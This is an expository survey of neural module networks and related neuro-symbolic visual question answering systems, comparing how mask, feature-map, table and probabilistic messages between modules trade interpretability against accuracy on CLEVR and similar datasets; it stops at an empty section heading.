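# The trade-off between interpretability and expressivity in neural module networks and other program-like architectures

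## How a network is assembled from modules for each question

A neural module network is a machine-learning system that builds a small neural network for each question it answers, using reusable parts called modules. (A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which a training procedure sets from examples.) Each module has one named job, such as finding dogs or counting, and the system connects a different selection of modules for each question. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the design in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015), which they published in 2016 as *Neural Module Networks*.

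The task was visual question answering, in which the system receives a picture and a question in ordinary English, such as "What color is the bird?", and returns a short answer. The same approach works on text, where a question may require finding several events in a paragraph and comparing the numbers attached to them.

Most systems of the time were holistic, meaning that they had no separate named parts and applied the same computation to every question. A convolutional network (the standard kind for images) turned the picture into numbers, a recurrent network, which processes words one after another, did the same for the question, and a classifier picked an answer from the two together. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, objected that this monolithic structure makes a model's behaviour hard to understand or explain. Another worry was that high scores might not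 reflect reasoning. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, gave the example of "What covers the ground?" People tend to ask this when the ground is covered in snow, so a model can do well by answering "snow" without using the picture.

Semantic parsing, an older tradition with the opposite strengths, translates a question into a logical expression and evaluates it against a database of facts. Every step has a fixed, known meaning, but a person or another system must first build the database. Andreas and colleagues still translated the question into a structured expression, but replaced the fixed logical operations with small neural networks that work directly on the image.

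### Parser and executor

The structured expression is the program: a list of which modules to run and how to connect them, written as nested function calls. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, divide the whole system into a parser, which turns the question into a program, and an executor, which runs the program on the image or text to produce the answer. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, use the terms program generator and execution engine, and write the pair as two functions:

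z = π(q),  a = φ(x, z)

Here q is the question, z the program, x the image and a the answer. The parser π does not take the image as input, so it produces the program before any part of the system has processed the image. In this basic form, the executor φ does not receive the question, so it cannot use anything in the question that the parser leaves out of the program.

*Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* (Gupta, Lin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example based on a written passage about football. The question "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?" becomes relocate(find-max-num(filter(find()))), which runs from the inside out. The find module marks every mention of a field goal, filter keeps those from the second quarter, find-max-num picks the longest, and relocate moves from that field goal to the name of its kicker.

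The parser in the original network learns nothing. It uses an off-the-shelf grammatical parser to find which words depend on which, reduces words to their base forms ("kites" to "kite", "were" to "be"), and keeps the part of the structure closest to the question word. Hand-written rules then remove words such as "the" and "might". A question about the colour of a truck becomes color(truck), and one that asks whether any circle lies beside a square becomes is(circle, next-to(square)). Further rules assign modules based only on the shape of this expression. The innermost terms become attend modules, and intermediate terms become re-attend modules if they have one argument or combine modules if they have two. The outermost term becomes a measure module for a yes-or-no question and a classify module for any other.

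### "Is there a red shape above a circle?"

For this question, which Andreas and colleagues use as an illustration, the program is:

measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))

The word before the square brackets gives the type of module, and the word inside them the particular instance. All attend modules have the same architecture, but attend[red] and attend[circle] have separate weights. The original kit contains five types:

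| Type | Receives | Returns | Intended job |
|---|---|---|---|
| attend | image | attention mask | mark the regions that fit a word |
| re-attend | attention mask | attention mask | shift the marked regions, for example upward |
| combine | two attention masks | attention mask | merge them, for example keep the overlap |
| classify | image and attention mask | answer | name a property of the marked region |
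| measure | attention mask | answer | judge existence or number |

An attention mask holds one number per region of the image, which measures how strongly that region is selected. An "answer" here is a set of probabilities, one for each possible answer. Module names vary between papers. *Survey of Recent Advances in Visual Question Answering* (2017) lists the same five modules as find, transform, combine, describe and measure, and "find" became the usual name for attend.

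Suppose the picture is a grid of three rows and three columns. A red square occupies the middle of the top row, a blue circle the centre, and a red triangle the bottom left corner. With the masks simplified to one digit per cell, a network that worked as intended would produce this:

```
attend[red]   attend[circle]   re-attend[above]   combine[and]
   0 1 0          0 0 0             0 1 0             0 1 0
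   0 0 0          0 1 0             0 0 0             0 0 0
   1 0 0          0 0 0             0 0 0             0 0 0
```

A small convolutional network first computes the image's features, which are several numbers describing each position. At each position, the attend[red] module multiplies these features by its own weight vector and sums the products. A high sum means that the position matches whatever the vector detects after training. The module outputs a mask with high values on the two red shapes. The attend[circle] module does the same with a different vector and marks the centre.

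The next module, re-attend[above], takes only the circle mask as input. One layer compresses the mask to 32 numbers and a second expands it back to full size. The weights of these two layers determine where the selection moves, which in this example is up one cell. Berlot-Attwell (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, points out that the module receives neither the image nor the question, so "above" has to be one fixed transformation of masks. That is good enough when all the shapes are the same size and sit on a grid, but it would work poorly for photographs, where the distance between an object and the thing above it depends on how large both are.

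Then combine[and] merges the two masks, one marking red regions and the other marking regions above a circle, with a convolution followed by a nonlinear function. Only the top middle cell is high in both masks. Finally, measure[is] maps the merged mask to probabilities for "yes" and "no". The masks are not scaled to a fixed total, so a module that receives only a mask can detect whether anything was found, or how much. If the red square were one cell to the right, combine[and] would return a nearly empty mask and the answer should be "no".

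The network for this question has five modules and is four deep. A question about a truck's colour would need only classify[color](attend[truck]), and the classify module would take the image as input again, because a mask records where the truck is but not its colour. Andreas and colleagues needed eight module instances to build 164 different layouts for questions about abstract shapes, the largest with six modules. For photographs they used 1,995 instances in 66,549 layouts, none with more than four modules. The program does not have to come from a parser. They note that someone searching an image collection could write a query such as IS(cat) AND NOT(IS(dog)) by hand and run it with the same trained modules.

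### Training from answers alone

A training example consists of an image, a question and the correct answer, and the rules supply the layout. The examples don't mark the regions that a module such as attend[red] should find. The last module always returns a probability for each answer, so the assembled network defines a probability p(y | q, x; θ), where y is the answer, q the question, x the image and θ the weights of all the modules. Training looks for the weights that make the correct answers most probable by maximising the sum of log p(y | q, x; θ) over the examples. When the network gives the correct answer too little probability, training works backwards from the last module and slightly adjusts the weights of every module involved. Some modules appear in many more questions than others, so the group used a training method that adapts the step size for each weight.

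Because this is end-task supervision, Andreas and colleagues call the names of the modules a "notational convenience". The module labelled attend[cat] does not start out as a cat detector, and no part of the training objective refers to cats. The instance combine[and] could just as well learn to compute a union as an intersection. Their later papers repeat the point. *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016), in which the same group's system learns to choose among candidate layouts, has a footnote describing the behaviour of the primitive functions as unknown. Hu and colleagues write that each module is merely a function with parameters, whose behaviour they do not restrict during training.

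Reuse pushes a module to compute what its name describes. The weights of attend[circle] are the same in every question that mentions a circle, whether it asks about something above the circle, below it or to its left, so a module that marked squares instead would make most of the answers wrong. This pressure is indirect, and it weakens when a module always appears with the same other modules. If attend[circle] only ever fed into re-attend[above], the first could learn to mark the cell above a circle and the second to pass its input along unchanged. The answers would stay the same even though neither module matched its name.

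On questions about shapes, the original module network reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for a holistic baseline and 63.0% for always giving the most common answer. After looking at examples, Andreas and colleagues also reported that the colour detectors and shifts of attention behaved as expected. A systematic check came only in 2020, when Subramanian and colleagues compared module outputs with human annotations and found that they often differed. One alternative is to train the network with an objective that depends on the modules' intermediate outputs. The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) calls this "deep supervision" and lists it as a potential advantage of modular designs. Deep supervision requires labels for the intermediate steps, which the original network did not use.

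Besides the chain of modules, the full model has a recurrent network that takes the whole question as input, but not the image, and predicts an answer by itself. The final prediction is a weighted geometric average of the two predictions. Andreas and colleagues added this network partly because their parser discards grammatical detail, reducing both "what is flying?" and "what are flying?" to what(fly), though the answers should be "kite" and "kites". The question alone can also suggest a sensible answer when the image is poor, such as "brown" for the colour of a bear. But the recurrent network bypasses the modules, so when it contributes much of the prediction, the masks explain only part of the result.

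### Interpretability and expressivity

The interpretability of a system like this depends on what a person can do with a single run of it. They can read the program and see whether it expresses the question. When the original parser turned "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" into be(people, likely), anyone could see that the program left out the work day. They can also check the intermediate outputs, for instance by overlaying the mask from attend[circle] on the picture. If the answer is wrong, they can try to trace the error to the program or to the first module whose output is wrong.

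All this concerns the steps, not what happens inside each module. Berlot-Attwell calls the ability to explain a decision step by step traceability, even when nobody can explain how a step was carried out. Locating errors is the most demanding of these uses because it only works if each module does what it is named for. If attend[circle] actually marks the cell above a circle, a person checking the masks will blame the wrong part.

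Expressivity is the range of functions from inputs to answers that the system can represent, and it has three sources. The first is coverage, the share of questions that the available operations can express as a program. Without find-max-num, for example, the football program has no step for "longest". Gupta and colleagues used 21,800 of the 96,567 questions in their source dataset, selecting them by their opening words so that their modules would cover them. This selection was a rule of thumb, so it doesn't measure coverage exactly, but they say that some of the remaining questions need reasoning that is hard to design modules for.

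A module's capacity is how complicated a function it can learn. Subramanian and colleagues compared ways to build a count module. Their system proposes boxes that might contain objects, and earlier modules assign each box i a probability pᵢ of being, say, a dog. The simplest count module returns the sum of the pᵢ and has no weights. It counts a dog twice if two boxes overlap on it, and it adds one dog to the count if twenty boxes without dogs each have a probability of 5%. A more flexible version applies small neural networks to the visual features of the selected boxes and can learn to correct these errors. But it can also learn to find the dogs itself, in which case training puts little pressure on the earlier modules to find them correctly.

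The third source is what modules may pass to one another. A mask over an image of H by W regions contains H × W numbers, and a person can judge it by laying it over the picture. The modules of Johnson and colleagues instead pass feature maps, which contain C × H × W numbers whose meaning is learned in training. Feature maps can therefore carry information about colour, shape or anything else from one module to the next, but a person cannot read them as directly as a mask.

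These sources can substitute for each other, so they are hard to study separately. Subramanian and colleagues argue that leaving out an operation pushes the remaining modules to do its work. Without find-max-num, for example, find has to select the longest touchdown when it should mark all of them. A system with enough capacity can therefore compensate for a missing operation, but its module names then no longer describe accurately what the modules do.

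A plausible conjecture is that interpretability and expressivity conflict, since fewer operations, simpler modules and narrower messages make the steps easier to check but limit what the system can represent. Descriptions of the field tend to stress interpretability. *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2025) credits modular architectures with step-by-step interpretability and intermediate states that humans can audit, and *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) calls the trace of a module network more transparent than an end-to-end model. These architectures have named steps by design, but whether the names are accurate has to be measured, and so does the effect of the restrictions on performance. The restrictions might reduce performance a lot, or hardly at all on questions that the operations cover, and a restricted system might even do better than an unrestricted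 one on new combinations of familiar parts.

### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from six collections of questions. They differ in whether people or templates produced the questions, and in whether each question comes with a correct program. If it does, researchers can test the executor on that program without the parser's mistakes affecting the result.

SHAPES, which Andreas and colleagues built for the original network, pairs 244 distinct yes-or-no questions with simple pictures of coloured shapes on a three-by-three grid, for a total of 15,616 examples. Every question comes with a correct parse. CLEVR has 100,000 computer-rendered images of cubes, spheres and cylinders and 853,554 distinct questions. Its makers generated the questions, each with a program, from 90 templates. Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, applied that method to about 113,000 real photographs. They generated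 22 million questions, each with a program, and cut them down to a balanced set of 1.7 million in which guessing succeeds less often.

People wrote the questions in the other three datasets. For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected about 760,000 questions on 204,721 photographs and 50,000 clip-art scenes, with ten human answers to each, and asked the writers to stump an imaginary smart robot. *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (Suhr, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced NLVR2, whose 107,292 examples each ask whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. The same sentence appears with pairs that make it true and pairs that make it false, so the wording alone does not reveal the answer. DROP (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is the text collection that Gupta and colleagues drew on. Its questions about Wikipedia passages require adding,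 counting, sorting or comparing, and the writers could submit only questions that an existing reading-comprehension model got wrong.

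## Why the steps can be inspected: what modules pass to one another

People inspect a module network by looking at what its modules pass to one another, because the weights inside a module are as hard to read as those of any other neural network. How much they learn depends on the format of these outputs. On a grid of 14 by 14 regions, a mask holds one number per region, or 196 in total. Johnson and colleagues use a grid of the same size but keep 128 numbers per region, so each of their feature maps holds 128 × 14 × 14 = 25,088 numbers, too many to show in a single picture.

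If a message between modules leaves out information, no amount of training lets the receiving module recover it. Suppose that a module receives only a mask m and computes an answer f(m). It must then return the same answer for any two pictures that produce the same mask. For example, a find[cube] module that works as named returns the same mask for a picture with a red cube and a picture with a blue cube in the same place. A later module can work out from this mask that each picture contains one cube, but it cannot tell the cube's colour, so any colour it returns is wrong for at least one of the pictures. A larger module would do no better, because the colour is not in its input.

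This is why the classify module of Andreas and colleagues receives the image as well as a mask, while their measure module receives only the mask. Hu and colleagues split their answer modules the same way in 2017. Their modules for existence, counting and comparing two counts use only masks. The modules that describe an object or compare two objects also use the image features, which they multiply by the mask and sum over the whole image.

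Strictly, the argument holds only for identical masks, and masks can differ slightly because their values are continuous. A network could in principle learn to mark red cubes with 0.9 and blue cubes with 0.8, and a later module could then recover the colour from the value. Someone viewing the mask as a heat map would see two slightly different shades and probably ignore the difference. A mask can therefore carry some hidden information, though a feature map on the same grid has 128 times as many numbers that could carry it.

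Counting objects from a mask is also difficult because the mask records how much of the grid the network has selected. A large cube near the camera may cover as many regions as three small ones, and two touching cubes can merge into a single patch. The count module of Hu and colleagues applies one linear layer to the mask and to its largest and smallest values. Their network answered 68.5% of CLEVR's counting questions correctly, compared with 83.7% of all questions. Some of that gap may come from the module's simplicity rather than from the mask.

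### Feature maps

Johnson and colleagues designed one architecture for all their modules. A module with a single input x computes

output = ReLU(x + F(x))

where F stands for two convolutional layers with the module's own weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Modules with two inputs, such as those for the union of two sets or the comparison of two sizes, first stack the two feature maps and compress the 256 numbers per region back to 128. After the last module, a classifier turns the final feature map into an answer.

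Because every message has the same shape, any valid program produces a working network. The designers had to list the functions but not decide what information each one needs, since a feature map can carry any of it. Adding the input x to the output of a module's layers makes this information easy to preserve, because a module whose layers output zero passes its input on unchanged. Training only has to find what the module should alter.

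When Johnson and colleagues trained this system on all 700,000 programs in CLEVR's training set, it answered 96.9% of the test questions correctly. With only 18,000 programs, it still answered 95.4% correctly. The best holistic baseline in their comparison reached 73.2%, and people recruited online reached 92.6%. The mask-based network of Hu and colleagues scored 13 points lower than the system trained on all the programs. That gap can't be attributed to using masks instead of feature maps alone, because the mask-based network also had simpler modules and took its image features from an older network.

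Suarez, Johnson and Li (2018), in *DDRprog*, built another network that passes feature maps, with 64 numbers per region, and reached 98.3%. Even a message this wide can lose information. The system chooses and runs its modules one at a time, and it handles a question with two branches by working through one branch and then the other. For "Is the red thing larger than the blue thing?", it first filters the feature map for red, after which it can no longer recover the blue object from the result. It therefore needed a special module at the branching point to bring the original image features back in. The network of Johnson and colleagues avoids this loss because each branch of its programs starts again from the image.

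A feature map has 128 numbers per region, so a person needs some way to turn it into a picture. Johnson and colleagues added up the scores for all possible answers to get a total, s, and computed how strongly s would respond to small changes in the last feature map, h. They displayed the length of this gradient, ∂s/∂h, at each region as a heat map. The heat maps highlighted the right objects even for long descriptions. Swapping a single module, for example "purple" for "blue" or "and" for "or", changed both the highlighted area and the answer. They concluded that the modules perform their intended functions.

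Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, accept that such pictures can be reasonable for the last module but consider them unreliable for earlier ones, because they also depend on the modules that follow. If h is the output of an intermediate module and D is everything that runs after it, then s = D(h), and the gradient is the derivative of D at h. Changing a later module leaves h unchanged but changes D, and so changes the picture. When Mascharka and colleagues replaced a later module that finds an object's colour with one that finds its size, the picture for an unchanged earlier step, which should mark a brown cylinder, looked different. Such a picture shows which regions affect the answer given the rest of the program, so finding out whether this step or a later one went wrong requires the output of the step itself.

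A trained decoder comes closer to that. In *CLEVR-Ref+*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) turned CLEVR's questions into descriptions such as "The cyan cubes", where the correct response is an outline of the objects described. They adapted the network of Johnson and colleagues by ending every program with a Segment module, which converts a feature map into an outline. They trained this module only on final outputs, but because all messages have the same shape, they could also attach it to any earlier module, and it produced clean outlines of the objects selected at each step. When the network ran correct programs, the average overlap between its final outline and the correct one (the area that both cover, divided by the area that either covers) was 0.816, against 0.561 for a holistic model. The network also correctly returned an empty outline for descriptions that matched nothing, although every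 description in training matched at least one object.

Liu and colleagues call this "direct and quantitative proof" that modules behave as intended. It is good evidence that the feature maps contain the right selection of objects, though Berlot-Attwell notes that one of the modules turned out to do preprocessing instead of the job in its name. The outlines also show only part of each feature map, because the decoder reduces the map to a selection of pixels. Later modules can still use whatever else the map contains, whereas if modules pass only masks, the heat map shows everything they pass.

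### Masks, with the image close at hand

Mascharka and colleagues wanted readable messages without the low accuracy of the earlier mask-based networks. Their Transparency by Design network (TbD) keeps Johnson and colleagues' parser and list of operations but uses a separate architecture for each kind of operation. Most modules receive a mask from the previous module and, directly from the image network, the features of the image (128 numbers per region).

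| Module | Receives | Returns | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | mask, image features | mask | keep the objects with some property, such as red |
| Relate | mask, image features | mask | mark the area left of, right of, behind or in front of an object |
| Same | mask, image features | mask | mark other objects that share a property with this one |
| And, Or | two masks | mask | intersection or union |
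| Query | mask, image features | feature map | extract a colour, shape, size, material or number |
| Compare | two feature maps | feature map | check whether two extracted properties match |

The same-mask argument does not apply to this arrangement. A Query module computes f(m, x) instead of f(m), where x is now the image features, so two pictures with the same mask can lead to different answers. The module multiplies the features by the mask, which leaves only those of the selected object. It can then answer that the cube is blue, and a person can still see from the mask which cube the answer refers to. The multiplication also forces the network to use its masks, whereas networks in some earlier designs could learn to ignore attention.

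Making the steps inspectable requires more design work. The And and Or modules use fixed formulas, with And taking the smaller of two mask values at each region and Or taking the larger. Relate has to move a selection across the whole picture, so the group built it from convolutional layers with widening gaps, which let a region receive information from up to 16 regions away. Same was the hardest to design. Its first version resembled Relate and did not perform well, and the group suspected that it had no way of storing which object the others should match. The final version finds the region with the highest mask value and multiplies the 128 numbers there with the 128 numbers at every other region, so that regions with similar properties stand out. Johnson and colleagues avoided this work by using one generic module for every operation.

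The first TbD network answered 98.7% of CLEVR's test questions correctly, compared with 96.9% for passing feature maps. It was about as accurate as the best holistic systems of the time, such as FiLM, in which the question rescales the image features (97.6%), and MAC, which repeats one general-purpose step instead of choosing among named modules (98.9%). On CLEVR, then, modules could pass masks without losing accuracy, as long as they also had access to the image. This is weaker evidence about harder questions, because scores so close to 100% leave little room for a difference to show. Suarez and colleagues already considered CLEVR effectively solved in 2018, with and without program labels.

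Mascharka and colleagues measured the correctness of the masks separately, because a model can answer correctly even when its masks are wrong. They used CLEVR's generator to produce 1,000 new images and 10,000 questions, along with the exact outline of every object. For each Attention module in each program, they checked whether the centre of mass of each marked region fell on an object the module should have selected. Precision is the share of marked regions that pass this test, and recall is the share of the correct objects that the masks cover.

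| Version of TbD | Precision | Recall | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| original, 14 × 14 grid | 0.41 | 0.86 | 98.7% |
| with a penalty on mask values | 0.90 | 0.92 | 98.5% |
| with the penalty and a 28 × 28 grid | 0.98 | 0.99 | 99.1% |

The original network's low precision came mostly from faint marks on the empty background. On objects alone, precision was already 0.95. The marks did not harm the answers, because those places contained nothing for a later Query module to pick up, so training on answers did not teach the network to remove them. But they might well confuse a person reading the mask. The group therefore added a small penalty to the training objective, proportional to the sum of all mask values, to discourage unnecessary marks.

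With the penalty alone, precision more than doubled and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, or about 300 of the 150,000 test questions. The loss is small, but larger than the variation between training runs that Mascharka and colleagues report for the final model (a standard deviation of 0.07 points). The penalty therefore traded some performance for interpretability. The finer grid then improved both. The paper does not report results for a finer grid without the penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty still lowers accuracy at that resolution.

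They got the idea for the finer grid from looking at the masks. In one example, the network had to find the object behind a blue rubber object and in front of a large cyan cylinder. On the 14 × 14 grid, the mask covered this narrow gap so coarsely that the network mistook the cylinder in the gap for a sphere. With four times as many regions, it marked the gap precisely and identified the cylinder. The larger grid increases the size of a mask from 196 to 784 numbers, but a person can read it just as easily, and perhaps more easily, because inspection depends less on how many values a message contains than on whether someone knows what they mean.

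The precision and recall figures cover only the Attention modules. For Relate and Same, the group showed examples in which the masks look right. Query and Compare return feature maps of 128 numbers per region, which a person cannot read. Mascharka and colleagues do not regard this as a problem, because notions such as "what shape" or "are the same number" have no place in the picture that a mask could highlight. That is true, but it still leaves steps that a person cannot inspect. TbD also uses Query for counting, so for a question such as "Are there more cubes than spheres?", a person can look at the masks for the cubes and the spheres but cannot read the two numbers that the network compares. If the masks are right and the answer is wrong, the error lies somewhere in the last steps.

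### A fault in the cube detector

CLEVR-CoGenT, a variant of CLEVR, tests whether a system can recognise shape and colour independently of each other. In condition A, which supplies the training data, all cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and all cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. Condition B swaps the two sets of colours. Spheres can have any colour in both conditions. A system that has learned what a cube is should recognise a red one, even though the training data contains none.

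TbD failed this test even though its masks are readable. After training on condition A, it scored 98.8% on new questions from condition A and 75.4% on condition B. Johnson and colleagues' network dropped from 96.6% to 73.7%. Training on answers could not teach either network to separate colour from shape. Johnson and colleagues note that if a model never sees red cubes, its training does not require it to learn that "red" refers to the colour and not to the shape.

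The masks helped locate the fault. Johnson and colleagues could compare scores by question type, and found that their model did no better than a holistic baseline on questions about an object's shape or colour. Mascharka and colleagues could inspect each detector. In a sample picture, Attention[cube] correctly marked a grey and a blue cube, but missed a cyan cube and put some weight on a brown cylinder. Attention[brown] marked a brown sphere and the brown cylinder, although the training images contained no brown cylinders. So the fault affected the shape detectors and not the colour detectors, a distinction that the overall score does not show.

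They confirmed it on their 1,000 images. The network identified an object's shape with probability 0.90 when the pairing of shape and colour was familiar, and 0.22 when it was swapped. For colour, the figures were 0.91 and 0.84. This difference makes sense because in condition A the colour of a cube or cylinder reveals its shape, while the shape only narrows the colour to four options. A detector can therefore rely on colour to identify shape, but not on shape to identify colour.

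The group then continued training on 3,000 images and 30,000 questions from condition B. Accuracy rose to 96.3% on condition B and fell from 98.8% to 96.9% on condition A. Shape recognition was 0.77 for the original pairings and 0.81 for the swapped ones, so the detectors had mostly stopped relying on colour but had become somewhat worse on cases they had previously handled well. After the same amount of extra data, the network of Johnson and colleagues reached 92.7% on condition B but fell to 76.1% on condition A. This difference is evidence for TbD's design, but it does not show that the masks are responsible, because the two networks also differ in the architecture of nearly every module.

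### Tables of objects

A mask shows where something is and leaves the person to see what it is. Symbolic systems put both into the message. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, convert the whole picture into a table before any program runs. One neural network finds the objects and names the shape, colour, material and size of each, and another estimates its position in space. The operations are ordinary Python functions, with no weights at all. For a picture with four objects, the table might look like this, with position simplified to a single number from left to right:

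| Object | Shape | Colour | Material | Size | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cylinder | red | metal | small | 1.2 |
| 2 | sphere | blue | rubber | large | 2.0 |
| 3 | cube | green | rubber | large | 3.1 |
| 4 | sphere | grey | metal | small | 4.5 |

The question "How many metal things are left of the green cube?" becomes count(filter[metal](relate[left](unique(filter[green](filter[cube](scene)))))). The two inner filters leave object 3. The unique function checks that exactly one object remains, relate[left] returns objects 1 and 2, filter[metal] keeps object 1, and count returns 1. Anyone can check each step by hand. Each function can do only what its name describes, so if the answer is wrong, either the table or the program is wrong.

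The system (NS-VQA) answered 99.8% of CLEVR's questions correctly, more than any of the networks above. It also needed far fewer programs for training. Yi and colleagues first trained the parser on 270 questions with correct programs, three for each of CLEVR's 90 question templates, and then on questions with answers only. Accuracy fell to 89.5% with two programs per template and to 74.4% with one.

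Fixed operations help the parser because they do not adapt to its mistakes. When an executor learns alongside the parser, its modules can adjust to a wrong program until the answers come out right. Yi and colleagues found that the system of Johnson and colleagues, given 9,000 correct programs, reproduced only about half of the programs and tended to produce long, wrong ones that still led to the right answer. Their own parser, given 500 correct programs, reproduced 88%. If the operations are fixed, a wrong program will usually give a wrong answer for at least one picture, and training on answers then pushes the parser towards the correct program.

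The same-mask argument applies even more strongly to tables. If two pictures produce the same table, the system gives both the same answer to any given question. CLEVR has three shapes, eight colours, two materials and two sizes, so the table can describe an object in only 96 ways, apart from its position. The table for one picture takes up less than 100 bytes, according to Yi and colleagues, whereas an attention-based system such as that of Johnson and colleagues needs at least 20,000 bytes for the image or its feature map. The table keeps everything important for CLEVR's questions, because CLEVR's makers generated the pictures and questions from exactly these properties. But no program could use it to answer a question about a scratch on a cube, because the table has no column for scratches.

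People have to specify a lot in advance. Yi and colleagues wrote the functions for set operations, comparisons, spatial relations and filtering by each property, and chose the table's columns and the values allowed in each. To train the networks that fill in the table, they generated 4,000 images along with the outline, properties and coordinates of every object. For scenes from the game Minecraft, they had to choose new columns for each object's category (one of twelve), its position on the ground and the direction it faces.

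Clean execution did not protect NS-VQA from errors in perception on CLEVR-CoGenT. It scored 99.8% on condition A and 63.9% on condition B, worse than either module network. The network that fills in the table had learned to infer shape from colour, as TbD's detectors had. Its errors were recorded in the table as facts, and the functions then computed correctly from wrong inputs. Separating perception from reasoning made the repair simple. Yi and colleagues trained a new shape recogniser on pictures without colour and left the parser and the functions unchanged. Accuracy on condition B rose to 98.4%, although the system had seen no data from that condition.

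### One probability for each object

The labelled properties take the most work to obtain of anything NS-VQA needs. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for them by keeping the operations fixed but making the messages probabilistic. A detector finds the objects in the picture, and an image network gives each object i a vector of features oᵢ. The message between two operations holds the probability, for each object, that it belongs to the current selection.

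Each property, such as colour, has a small network u that maps an object's features into a space for that property, and each value, such as red, has a learned vector v in this space. The probability that object i is red is

P(i is red) = σ((⟨u(oᵢ), v⟩ − γ) / τ)

where ⟨ , ⟩ measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, γ and τ are constants, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The operations are short formulas on these numbers. Filtering takes the smaller of the incoming probability and the probability that the object has the property, so for the question "How many red cubes are there?" the messages might be:

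| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | Object 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all objects | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| after filter[red] | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| probability of being a cube | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| after filter[cube] | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Count adds up the last row and gets 1.06, which rounds to one. The operation for existence questions takes the largest value, 0.97. The "left of" operation multiplies each object's probability of being the reference object by the probability that another object lies to its left, and sums the products. All these formulas have gradients, so training on a wrong answer can adjust the vector for red or the network for colour even if no one has labelled a red object. Like TbD's modules, the operations can use the objects' features at every step. But they use them only through the named properties, so a step is much less able to do something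 other than what its name suggests.

The concept learner reached 98.9% on CLEVR with 5,000 training images, less than a tenth of the full set, and 99.2% with all of them. TbD reached 54.2% with a tenth of the images. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to TbD having to learn from examples how to carry out operations such as counting, while also learning what red looks like and how to translate a question. Their system has to learn only the last two.

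They checked whether the objects alone might account for the advantage by feeding object features into TbD in place of its grid. Accuracy on the full data fell from 99.1% to 84.1%. This is not quite a fair test, because the adapted layers treated the objects as an ordered row, though their order means nothing. It does show that a list of objects is of little use to a module designed for a grid. The form of the message and the operations have to suit each other, and counting illustrates this well:

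| System | What the counting step receives | Counting questions | All CLEVR questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | mask over regions | 68.5% | 83.7% |
| Johnson and colleagues | feature map | 92.7% | 96.9% |
| Mascharka and colleagues, final version | mask and image features | 97.6% | 99.1% |
| Mao and colleagues | one probability per object | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| Yi and colleagues | list of objects | 99.7% | 99.8% |

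The systems differ in their image networks and training labels, so gaps of a point or two mean little, but the contrast between the mask over regions and the probabilities over objects is too large to dismiss. Both messages hold one number per unit. The one over objects is far shorter, yet it supports much better counting because the detector has already separated the objects and a simple sum is enough. So a narrow message need not limit a system much if its units are what the questions are about. CLEVR makes this easy because its pictures contain at most ten objects, all simple solids on a plain background.

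When something goes wrong, the trace is often specific enough to find the cause. In one example from Mao and colleagues, a question asks for the colour of the big box to the left of the blue metal cylinder, and the program stops at the first step because it finds no blue metal cylinder. The properties assigned to the objects show that this happened because the system had classified the cylinder as rubber. Another question mentions "the big metal object" in a picture with more than one, and the system reports an ambiguous reference instead of guessing. NS-VQA, by comparison, raises an error flag when the types of two operations don't match, but then picks an answer at random.

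Mao and colleagues needed neither program labels nor labels for the properties of objects, but they did specify a lot by hand:

- thirteen operations, with the type of each input and output and the formula for each
- the words that name concepts, such as "red", "left" or "shape", which hand-coded rules pick out of the question
- an order of lessons for training, from questions about single objects in scenes with few objects to the full set

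The detector was also trained separately, on 4,000 generated images with a box drawn around each object. The order of lessons was essential. The perception network did no better than random guessing unless training started with small scenes, and joint training of perception and parser failed to converge unless it started with simple questions. In the last stage of training, the system searches for programs that give the right answer. Berlot-Attwell learned by writing to the group that they had limited this search to templates taken from CLEVR's correct programs. The training data therefore doesn't show which program belongs to which question, but the templates do give the system information about the form of correct programs.

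The CLEVR-CoGenT result needs similar caution. The concept learner scored 98.8% on condition A and 98.9% on condition B. But Mao and colleagues had already trained the networks for colour, shape and the other properties, and kept them fixed. They used condition A to learn only the concept vectors and the parser. They report that if the system learns its visual concepts directly from condition A, it too classifies shapes by colour. In all four systems, the confusion arose in perception, and none of their message formats prevented it.

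Adding a concept is easier than in the other designs, because a new colour needs only a new vector in the existing space for colours. Mao and colleagues trained their system on pictures without purple objects and then on 100 pictures with them. It correctly answered 93.9% of the questions about pictures with purple objects, 6.1 percentage points more than TbD. A person still has to write any new kind of operation. For the Minecraft scenes, the group wrote two more, including one that finds the object that is "most" something, such as closest. Berlot-Attwell describes a trade-off in which fixed operations make every step of the execution traceable, but the system cannot extend its own language. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) still presents the concept learner, with its learned concepts and symbolic executor, as a framework for understanding visual scenes.

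Photographs are harder to handle than rendered solids. Mao and colleagues tested their system on real photographs in which people had marked the regions needed for each question. They returned to a grammatical parser to produce the programs, as in the original module network, and the system's accuracy was comparable to that of two baselines that leave no trace of their steps. For one photograph, the system answered a question about a cake correctly, but the trace shows that it had selected a dish. The answer alone would not have revealed this mistake. The trace doesn't show why the features of the dish came so close to the vector for "cake", because that comparison takes place inside the perception network.

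## What a fixed set of operations cannot express

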